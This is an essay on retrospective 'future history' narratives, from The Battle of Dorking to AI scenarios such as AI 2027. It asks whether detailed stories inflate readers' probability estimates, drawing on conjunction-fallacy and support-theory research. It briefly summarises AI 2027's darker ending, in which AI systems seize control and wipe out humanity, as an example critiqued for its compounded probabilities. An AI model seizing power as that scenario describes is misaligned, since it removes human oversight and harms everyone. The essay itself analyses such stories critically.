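# Stories Told from the Future and the Judged Probability of Technology Risks

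## Stories told as if looking back from the future

Writers who want to warn about a technology sometimes use a retrospective frame, in which a narrator in the future looks back and explains how a disaster happened. The device goes back at least to the 1870s, and writers now use it for artificial intelligence. It is one way of writing a scenario, a described sequence of future events leading to an outcome. People who read scenarios tend to form some sense of how likely the events are, and critics of the retrospective frame suspect that it leads readers to overestimate that likelihood.

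Take an invented disaster. A forecaster might write:

> Over the next ten years, a faulty update to the software that balances electricity supply could black out several countries for days. Many grid operators now buy that software from the same two suppliers and are cutting the crews who can run the grid by hand.

A historian of 2040 might tell it like this:

> The blackout of March 2031, which left Lisbon without power for nine days, began with a four-second software update. By then, two suppliers ran the software that balanced the power grids in nineteen countries, and most operators had laid off the crews who could do this by hand. An engineer in Rotterdam had reported the fault in January, but nobody opened the report until April.

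Both passages rest on the same two causal claims, about shared suppliers and shrinking crews. The date, the engineer and the nine days in the second passage are invented, so they give a reader no better grounds for estimating the chance of such a blackout. The second passage still reads very differently. It drops the word "could", which reminded readers that the update might install without trouble, and it narrows a ten-year window to one month. It also includes someone who saw the fault coming, which makes the blackout look foreseeable as well as real, and people for readers to feel sorry for.

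### From invasion stories to AI

In May 1871, soon after Germany had beaten France, *Blackwood's Magazine* printed an anonymous story in which a grandfather tells his grandchildren about the invasion of England fifty years earlier. The story, *The Battle of Dorking*, was by George Chesney, a serving army officer who meant it as a warning, according to the university exhibit of the same name at Deakin Exhibits Online. Chesney gives the invasion many causes. Troops leave for India and Canada, the navy scatters across distant seas, and an indignant public pushes the government into declaring war. The enemy then uses a new weapon to sink most of the remaining fleet in a few minutes. The government had been warned of the invention, and the old man tells the children, "We had plenty of warnings, if we had only made use of them."

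The story had enough effect that the prime minister, William Gladstone, attacked it. In a speech on 2 September 1871, he cautioned the nation against alarmism with Chesney's story in mind, according to the *Riddle of the Sands* website's page on *The Battle of Dorking*.

Bellamy (1888) used the same device for a hopeful story, the utopia *Looking Backward*. Its preface is dated Boston, December 2000, and addresses readers who find their just and simple social order so natural that they can hardly believe it is less than a century old. In a postscript, Bellamy said outside the fiction that he meant the book "in all seriousness" as a forecast. He argued that great changes come fast once they start, citing German unity, which looked hopelessly remote in 1864 and was complete seven years later. He admitted that such precedents do not prove that any particular transformation is coming. The story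 presents the new society as fact, and much of the argument for expecting it soon is in the postscript.

H. G. Wells had written stories about the future but dropped the form when he set out to make serious forecasts. In a footnote to *Anticipations*, Wells (1902) complained that fiction "permits of no open alternatives" and that its need to keep up an illusion leaves too little room for demonstration. The blackout history, for example, describes the update failing and leaves out the many years in which it installs safely. Another remark in the footnote can be used in fiction's defence. Wells thought the form "carries with it something of disavowal", and readers may discount a story because they know somebody made it up.

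A story that looks like scholarship can be easier to misread. Young (1958), in *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, has a narrator in 2034 explain the unrest of the year before, when crowds gutted the Ministry of Education and destroyed an atomic station at South Shields. The narrator grants that officials blundered, but traces the anger to more than a century of selecting people by intelligence. He judges the unrest poorly despite his hindsight, and a closing footnote reports that he was killed in riots in May 2034. Time's *Education* column recognised the book as a spoof. Many other readers misread it, and Ashenden (2026), in *What Michael Young actually said*, partly blames the form, because the book is a polemic that looks like a history, with one real century followed by an imagined one. Young was still correcting the record four decades later in *Down with meritocracy* (2001), where he called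 the book "a satire meant to be a warning" and regretted that Tony Blair had adopted the word "meritocracy" as praise. These misreadings concern Young's politics more than anybody's estimate of a revolt in 2033. But mixing real and invented history matters for probability too, because a reader who recognises the real events in the early chapters may extend some of that trust to the invented ones later.

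Stories about climate change brought the device back to technology and its side effects. In *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, Oreskes and Conway (2013), both historians of science, imagine a historian in the Second People's Republic of China who looks back on the end of Western culture in 2073. They say they are blending history with science fiction. Their narrator finds the consequences of Western conduct "not only predictable, but predicted", the same complaint Chesney's grandfather makes. The essay dates the Great Collapse and its mass migration to 2074, while the book version (Oreskes, 2014) dates the Great Collapse to 2093. Dates in such stories can look like precise estimates, but they are closer to fictional details.

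Some AI scenarios look back from the future, while others narrate future events in the present tense. *Dateline*, by the futurist David Wood (2024), opens on 1 January 2036 with humanity finished, and presents what follows as the recollections of an artificial intelligence. The research firm Citrini's February 2026 memo about an economic crisis also looks back, from 2028. Despite its title, Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is mostly in the present tense, apart from background on the years before publication: "In 2033, about 40 million humanoid robots are shipped." The dated scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also use the present tense ("The AI hype cycle peaks"), as does the widely read AI 2027. The narrators of these present-tense scenarios state each event as flatly as a historian would, but they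 follow events as they happen and don't explain in hindsight how they came about.

### Four ingredients

A retrospective story usually combines four elements that can occur separately. It describes the steps that caused an outcome, and it states that outcome as fact, without "could" or "might". Its narrator speaks in the past tense, already knows the ending and can pick out which earlier events mattered. Readers may also become absorbed in the story through attention, imagery and feeling, a state psychologists call transportation.

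| Work | Causal detail | Outcome stated as fact | Past-tense point of view | Pull towards absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney | High | Yes | Yes | Strong: a family, a battle, an ashamed old man |
| Young | High | Yes | Yes | Weaker: imitates an academic essay |
| Laine | High | Yes | Mostly no | Weaker: almost no characters |
| Wells | High | No | No | Weak: open argument |

Wells's forecast is as full of causes as Chesney's story. It starts with the coal mines that needed pumping engines, moves to the width of a horse cart, and ends with the future of the railway. A writer can therefore give detail without writing fiction, and can also state an outcome as fact without giving detail, as in "the grid failed in 2031", which contains only an outcome in the past tense.

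Most experiments vary only one of the four ingredients: how detailed a scenario is, whether people are told how things turned out, whether they imagine an outcome, or how absorbed they are in a story. Evidence that added detail raises estimates is therefore not evidence that the past tense does. The separate effects shouldn't be added together either, because the ingredients may overlap, since an absorbed reader has presumably already taken in the detail.

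### Plausible, probable, worrying, worth acting on

Plausibility is how easily a reader can imagine an event happening. Judged probability is the chance the reader gives it, as a number or a rating. The two often differ. A reader can easily imagine a particular ticket winning the lottery, though its chance is one in many millions. People blur the difference in ordinary talk. One commenter on Laine's scenario called a passage about controlling AI systems' goals "somewhat plausible and big if true", a sensible reaction that includes no estimate of the probability.

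Worry depends on stakes and dread as well as probability, so reading about the people of Lisbon can make someone fear the blackout more without thinking it more likely. Support for a policy also depends on what the policy costs and whether it would work. Suppose the blackout would cost €200 billion, and a rule requiring manual crews would cut its chance over ten years from 2% to 1%. The rule would be worth up to €2 billion in avoided expected losses, so someone who thinks the blackout very unlikely still has good reason to support it.

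A study that finds more worry, or more support for regulation, does not show that people judge the risk to be more probable. Gladstone's charge of alarmism does not separate worry from judged probability, since a story can alarm people by frightening them or by convincing them that an invasion is likely.

### Three tests for inflation

Inflation here means a larger rise in judged probability than the information in the story justifies. Some rises are justified, because a reader can learn something true from a story. For example, a reader who learns from the blackout history that two suppliers serve most of the grid, and confirms it, should think a widespread failure more likely than before.

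**Incoherence.** A whole cannot be more probable than one of its parts. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A reader might give a 6% probability to a blackout across several countries caused by a faulty update, and 4% to such a blackout from any cause over the same period. Those numbers cannot both be right, and we can see this without waiting until 2031. But the test does not show which number to change. The 6% may be too high, or the 4% may be too low because the reader had never thought about software.

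**An unjustified difference between comparable readers.** An experimenter assigns people at random to read the forecast or the history, and compares their estimates. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. Whether the gap is justified depends on what the two versions tell people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, puts it this way:

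odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | disaster coming) / P(text | no disaster coming).

The fraction measures how much more likely the text is to exist if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. A writer can invent an ending either way, so the fraction for the ending is about one, and the ending shouldn't change the odds. A checkable fact about suppliers can have a fraction well above one, so a clean test must put the same checkable facts in both versions. Even then, a gap shows only that the frame changed readers' estimates, not that the story made them too high, because the forecast's readers may have been too low to begin with.

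Comparing readers' forecasts with later events is the most direct way to test which readers were closer to the truth, but it is also the hardest. One outcome shows very little, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Researchers need many forecasts to check whether about one in ten of the events that people rated at 10% happened. A single hit or miss by Wells proves equally little. In the opening chapter of *Anticipations*, which is nonfiction, he correctly predicted wide roads for motor traffic, with opposing streams kept apart and bridges at the junctions, but he also wrongly judged that flying would probably never seriously change transport.

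Another difficulty is that warnings may change what happens. Wood describes the 2036 story as "a self-unfulfilling scenario". If people read it, act on it and avoid the disaster, a reader who had thought the disaster likely could later appear to have been wrong, even if that judgment was right at the time.

### Two views of the same rise

People can agree that reading these stories raises the probability readers assign to technology risks, but disagree about whether readers' estimates were accurate beforehand.

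On one view, the judged probability rises more than it should, because a settled ending, vivid details and an absorbing plot feel like evidence but supply little of it. The problem is worst in long stories, where each added step makes the whole sequence less probable but may make the story more convincing. The same happens in the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

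On the other view, readers initially underestimate the risk because people find it hard to take seriously a disaster they have never experienced, and a concrete story shows them ways it could happen that an abstract forecast leaves out. Some or all of the rise in their estimates would then be a correction, and readers who saw only the forecast would still be underestimating the risk.

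## The view that detailed stories make events seem too likely

The case against detailed stories starts from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Adding a step to a story almost always makes the whole story less probable, even though it can make the story more plausible.

The loss is bigger than it looks. Suppose the history of the 2031 blackout has six steps: two suppliers take over the market, grid operators lay off their manual crews, a supplier ships a faulty update, an engineer's warning goes unread, the update brings down the grid, and nobody can restore power for days. Suppose also that each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is

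P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₆ | A₁ to A₅) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

where the vertical bar means "given". A reader who asks at each step whether it would probably happen can answer yes six times, and the story still has a 74% chance of going differently. Twelve such steps would leave only 7%. These figures apply to one particular story, though. A storm or a cyberattack could also bring down the grid, so the chance of a long blackout from any cause is higher than 26%.

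### The experiments of 1983

The main evidence that added detail raises people's estimates comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In April 1982, according to Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely various events were in 1983. The students chose from nine answers, from less than 0.01% up to 50% or more. Half of them judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. Any such Californian flood is also a North American flood, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2% for the flood. (These are geometric means, which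 limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

That July, they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations.

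The gap was smaller for a question about oil. People put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that the gap was smaller because a huge fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect with a crime. They described a Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. They asked 171 students to rank the conclusions the police might reach by probability. For about half the students, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For the rest, it said that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The version with the motive is less probable because it excludes murders for revenge or in self-defence. Yet 50% of the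 students who saw it ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the version without a motive.

Different people judged each version, so the contradiction is between groups drawn from the same pool, not between one forecaster's answers. Tversky and Kahneman thought this design was closer to ordinary life, where an analyst considers one scenario and has no reason to compare it with the outcome alone. Readers of *The Battle of Dorking* were in the same position, since they weren't first asked to judge a one-line forecast of an invasion.

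Tversky and Kahneman built their questions to produce errors, and they say the results do not show how common such errors are. The gap on the Poland question is also only a third of a percentage point, and a threefold difference between two tiny probabilities doesn't mean that a story would turn a 10% estimate into 30%.

### Why a supplied cause raises the estimate

When people read about a cause and an effect together, they naturally consider how strongly the one would bring about the other. That is only part of what the question asks, because

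P(cause and effect) = P(cause) × P(effect | cause).

A forecaster might see a 1% chance that Russia will invade Poland, and a 40% chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The chance of both is then 0.4%. But a sentence describing both events brings the 40% to mind, and Tversky and Kahneman propose that this figure is an anchor, a starting number that biases the final estimate towards it.

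In a question about a health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable: that a randomly chosen Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second. Other students compared Mr F.'s heart attack with a version in which Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The individual probabilities were the same, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and only 29% made the error. Details therefore mislead people more when they explain one another, as most details in a history of a disaster do.

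Tversky and Kahneman also found that mentioning a motive raises estimates when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. Their critics can therefore argue that a forecaster who had overlooked a real route to a crisis should raise the estimate on hearing about it. Naming the ways an event could happen is called unpacking, and it may correct an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman describe the flood question in much this way, as a reminder that an expected Californian earthquake could cause a flood. Perhaps the students who said 2.2% had forgotten about earthquakes and should have said 4%.

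Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on probabilities. But they object to using scenarios as the main instrument for estimating probability, which they call potentially "highly misleading". A lawyer who guesses at a missing motive, for example, can make a case more coherent and persuasive while making it less likely to be true. They also warn that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. It is easy to imagine a careful plan succeeding, for example, because success follows one path, while failure could happen in many ways.

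### Did people misunderstand the question?

Most of the argument over these results concerns another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85% chose the combination. They attributed this to the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. In their account, students chose the combination because Linda seems more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

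Critics replied that people may have answered a different question from the one the experimenters intended. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or credible. A listener also assumes that a speaker has a reason for describing Linda, and the description would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the 18 made the usual error. Only seven of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who made the error gave no mathematical explanation.

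The study was small, but its point applies to stories about technology. A reader who calls the blackout history "quite probable" may mean only that it is coherent. Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote the philosopher Stephen Stich, who worried in 1985 that the conjunction fallacy might distort people's estimates of nuclear reactor failures. If people are reporting plausibility rather than probability, that worry is partly misplaced. This explanation works less well for the flood and Poland questions, because people had to answer those with a percentage.

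The wording of a question also affects how many people make the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 25% when the question asked "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11% when people also had to estimate the number of men over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people makes it easy to see one group inside another, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought asking for counts removes the non-mathematical meanings of "probability".

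Hertwig also objected to the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means that both groups were invited, and some people might similarly read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who is a bank teller or a feminist. He and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda were "bank tellers", "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". The last phrase rules out the reading that Hertwig suspected. He predicted that it would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

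The results partly supported both men. People made the error with the clumsier phrase when they also judged other groups, such as high school teachers, but not when they judged the phrase alone. Kahneman called that result "a complete surprise". He concluded that people read a single item analytically but picture a typical member of each group when they compare several. Hertwig noticed that adding five other groups had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combination almost unchanged, so experimenters could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different comparisons. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the representativeness heuristic.

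Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people after publicly committing to their methods. They left out the other groups, as in the conditions where Hertwig's phrase had worked, but this time the phrase made no difference.

| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Other groups judged | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
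|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The replication also included James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, but the error did not appear in his case. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like James were Republicans and that about 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. In the 2001 experiments, the description of James had produced the error only some of the time. Adding a fitting detail to an unlikely description does not reliably raise the estimate, and Chandrashekar and colleagues think the mixed result suggests that the effect depends on context.

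Other experiments reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), cite studies in which 10% to 50% of people make the error when they place bets or choose among options that make the meaning of "and" clear, compared with more than 80% in the original Linda experiment. They attribute the remaining errors to random noise in otherwise sound reasoning. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), Charness and colleagues found that a financial incentive cut the rate from 58% to 33%.

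The error also occurs in games where people can work out the odds. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, used a task in which a single player competes with a team of two, and both teammates must draw a blue chip for the team to win. If the single player has a 20% chance of drawing one and the teammates have 20% and 80%, the team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Some adults still back the team, as if the strong player made up for the weak one. Adults who made this mistake more often also tended to make more mistakes about people like Linda. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips.

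Critics have shown that the famous rates above 80% exaggerate the problem, but not that it is only a misunderstanding. It still appears when participants place bets, when the wording is clearer, and in a large replication. Most of this later work concerns personality sketches and games, so it supports the forecasting results only indirectly.

### From one added event to a long story

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting questions added a single event to a single sentence. A scenario such as AI 2027 contains dozens of events, and an experiment on one added cause doesn't measure how much a long chain of them raises estimates. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed a sample of experiments from 1983 to 2016 and found that most covered a narrow part of the possible cases, so much is still unknown even about short questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's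 exercises, in which experts worked through several scenarios, are closer to how people use scenarios.

The judgments people made in these experiments also differ from the ones a warning is meant to change. The forecasters in Istanbul judged the invasion and the diplomatic break together, but someone who finishes the blackout history is more likely to wonder about long blackouts in general. A reader who gives the exact story a 5% chance should, to be consistent, give at least 5% to a long blackout from any cause, so overestimating the story ought to raise the broader estimate too. It may not, because people are often inconsistent, and the experiments did not test this.

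Even so, long stories seem well suited to producing the error. Their steps help explain one another, as age helps explain heart attacks, and readers don't see the outcome on its own for comparison. Readers also have to keep track of many steps. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* found that people's estimates came closer to the product of the individual probabilities when they had memory aids, which readers of a long story lack unless they write the steps down.

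Length could also make a story less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman found that people thought it unlikely that a man was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby, because the two traits clashed. A long scenario gives readers more chances to find a detail that seems wrong and then doubt the rest. A skilled writer will remove most such details, which makes the story more convincing without adding evidence.

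### Warnings about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, is also one of the best-known critics of detailed scenarios. In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he asks how the forecasters in Istanbul could have avoided their mistake when each saw only one version. He answers that the word "and" should have alarmed them, and that they should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. They could also have thought about other reasons for a diplomatic break, which would have raised the estimate for a break alone.

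Yudkowsky suggests measuring the "absurdity" of each claim in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding the bits together. His example is an early-1980s forecast that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments. Yudkowsky gives the cut one bit, or 50%, and the support for unwed mothers four bits, or about 6%, for a total of five bits, or about 3%. Somebody who averaged the two instead would get two and a half bits, or about 18%, and would think the pair of policies about three times as likely as support for unwed mothers alone. In one experiment, 68% of people did rank the pair as more likely. Each 80% step in the blackout story adds only about a third of a bit, which is why no single step seems to make the story much less likely.

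Yudkowsky also warns against treating evidence for one part of a story as support for the whole. Someone might describe a nanotechnology war that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement. Evidence that such weapons are possible does not show that China will be the country to refuse, so he would ask how the forecaster knows that detail. Similarly, a reader of the blackout history can check how many suppliers serve the grid, but confirming that number does not support the part about the engineer in Rotterdam.

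In a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky applies the argument to spending. He suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese nanotechnology attack than for a defence against one from anywhere, although the general defence would be more useful. He cites a 1993 study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered less for wider cover: $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip. These figures measure what people would pay, and a vivid picture of a hijacked plane might lead them to offer more out of dread without changing their estimate of the odds.

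Yudkowsky does not conclude from this that the risk of extinction is low. Detailed reassurances have the same flaw as detailed warnings, because a claim that we are safe thanks to five separate safeguards can fail if any one of them does. Humanity could also die out in many different ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. For example, seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each add up to a 52% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.9⁷). A reader could therefore give too much probability to one AI disaster story and too little to AI disasters as a whole.

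The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a similar argument against AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its darker ending, a series of increasingly capable AI systems takes control of the world and wipes out humanity. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and compares its appeal to that of the Linda problem. He objects that it leaves out the probabilities of other futures, and that its thriller-like scenes distract readers from missing explanations. For example, when the scenario reaches its third AI system, it moves to a presidential briefing with little explanation of how anyone built the system.

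Marcus then supposes that the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, and he concludes that the probability of the darker ending is "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus's multiplication is correct, but his result depends heavily on the assumption, made for simplicity, that the steps are independent. The conjunction rule uses the probability of each step *given the earlier ones*. If AI systems become very good at AI research, then better memory and better reasoning methods become more likely. Eight steps at 80% each, given the ones before, would leave a 17% chance. The answer depends almost entirely on these figures, and nobody knows the right ones. Marcus was writing in the spring of 2025, and progress has since overtaken some of his doubts about AI agents. Each step that has already happened drops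 out of the multiplication, which by his own figures makes the story twenty times more likely.

AI could destroy humanity without following the path in AI 2027, just as a blackout could begin with a storm, so a very low probability for the exact story would not settle how large the risk is. Marcus gives separate reasons for thinking that machines may never go rogue, and those bear more directly on the size of the risk. He has no measurements of what readers believed after finishing the scenario, so his comparison with Linda is a reasonable guess about how they might go wrong.

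### The likeliest path and the likely date

A writer can also mislead readers about timing even when each step is reasonable on its own. Writers often build a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. Each step is then a mode, the single most likely value, but readers may take the final date for a median, the date the event is equally likely to happen before or after. In technology forecasts the two can be years apart, because a step can take much longer than expected, but its duration can't fall below zero.

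Suppose a technology needs six breakthroughs, one after another. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, independently of the others. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each breakthrough will describe the technology arriving in six years, which is the fastest possible time. This is the most likely single path, but its probability is only 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. The median arrival time is ten years and the average is 10.8.

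Critics made this objection to AI 2027. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as advanced as the scenario describes was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, though they defended 2027 as a plausible year close to the most likely one. Some readers answered that a step-by-step plan naturally leaves out the individually unpredictable delays that a median has to allow for.

The objection is about when the technology will arrive, and it leaves open whether it will arrive at all. In the example with six breakthroughs, the technology always arrives eventually, but a reader who took the scenario's final date as a forecast would expect it four years too early and would greatly overestimate the probability that it arrives within six years.

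## The view that concrete stories correct underestimated risks

People who defend concrete stories think readers' first estimates of risk are often too low. Someone who has never considered how a software update could bring down a power grid will probably leave out that possibility when estimating the chance of a long blackout, and a story can bring it to their attention.

Researchers have long suspected that people neglect disasters they can't picture. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to plan for. Kates blamed an inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred". By that reasoning, people should be even worse at anticipating disasters from a new technology, because they have no past ones to remember.

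But people overestimate some dangers. Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Typical estimates were 564 for tornadoes, which actually killed about 100, and 1,476 for diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000. The two newspapers the researchers checked covered tornado deaths but almost never mentioned diabetes. A story about someone dying of diabetes would probably have improved people's estimates, but another story about a tornado would probably have made them worse.

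### Missing branches

In their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice missing possibilities. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided the delays among the branches.

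Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have assigned all the delays from those causes to "other". They assigned only a small part of them there, and professional mechanics did almost as badly.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
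| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People who saw a shortened tree attributed most of the delays from the missing branches to the branches they could see. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of delays, while those who saw the first shortened tree blamed it for 43%.

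These figures show how people divided up failures that had already happened. A second study, closer to the question about stories, looked at how likely people thought a failure was. According to Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. Leaving out causes had lowered the estimate for the whole category, and defenders of concrete stories think the same thing happens when a forecast mentions a disaster without describing how it could come about.

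Other results in *Fault Trees* support the defenders' view less. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgments. When the experimenters split one branch into two, people thought it mattered more, although the split added no new cause.

### Support theory

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

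s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description tends to increase its support. It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it draws attention to the ones they remembered.

Suppose a reader's support for a long blackout is 2 and the support for no long blackout is 8, so the judged probability is 20%. Naming storms, cyberattacks and faulty updates might raise the support for a blackout to 3, and the probability to 3/11, or 27%. A warning story usually details only the disaster in this way, but also naming the things that prevent blackouts, such as spare transformers and help from neighbouring grids, might raise the support for no blackout to 12 and bring the probability back to 20%.

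In one experiment, people gave a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged the causes separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The death rates that Slovic and colleagues list imply that disease caused about nine in ten American deaths in the 1970s, so judging the causes separately brought people closer to the truth.

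Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. They used phone numbers, which give no hint about family size, because people might take a question about cancer, for example, as a hint that cancer is common.

Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group judged the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and the possibilities that "none of the above" had covered in the shorter list now got 69% in total. Pain in the lower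 right abdomen is a classic sign of appendicitis, so the doctors with the shorter list had probably overlooked an important possibility.

Unpacking can also push estimates too high. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them to judge one of four outcomes:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
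- living between one and ten years: 55%
- living more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these futures must happen to the man, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. All four were also higher than the frequencies in published studies. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the other three, which nobody had described to them. When medical students judged only whether the same patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So a reader who considers one detailed future, with the alternatives left vague, is poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

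Unpacking a category into examples can lower its judged probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference, while naming unusual ones reduced the category's judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease. Illustrating the danger of AI with a strange and unlikely disaster may therefore make readers less worried about AI disasters in general.

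Support theory predicts which way estimates will move, but not whether they will become more accurate. In the experiments where the right answer is known, unpacking made estimates more accurate for deaths from natural causes and less accurate for the heart attack patient.

### Ten routes to a blackout

Suppose a long blackout could happen in ten ways, among them a faulty update, a cyberattack, a winter storm and a fuel shortage, and that each has a 3% chance of causing one in the next decade. If the ten are independent, then

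P(at least one) = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A reader who judges the ten stories one at a time could correctly find each unlikely and wrongly conclude that there is little to worry about.

The total depends heavily on the 3% chance assigned to each route. If each route has a 1% chance, the total is about 10%, and if each has a 6% chance, it is 46%. A reader who overestimates the chance of every route, as the physicians did with every outcome, will overestimate the total too.

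It also depends on how the routes are related. If no two of them could happen in the same decade, the chances would simply add up to 30%. More often, routes share a cause, which makes them tend to happen together and lowers the total. Suppose there is a 30% chance that grid operators neglect maintenance, that each route then has a 10% chance, and that nothing goes wrong otherwise. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is

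0.3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.20.

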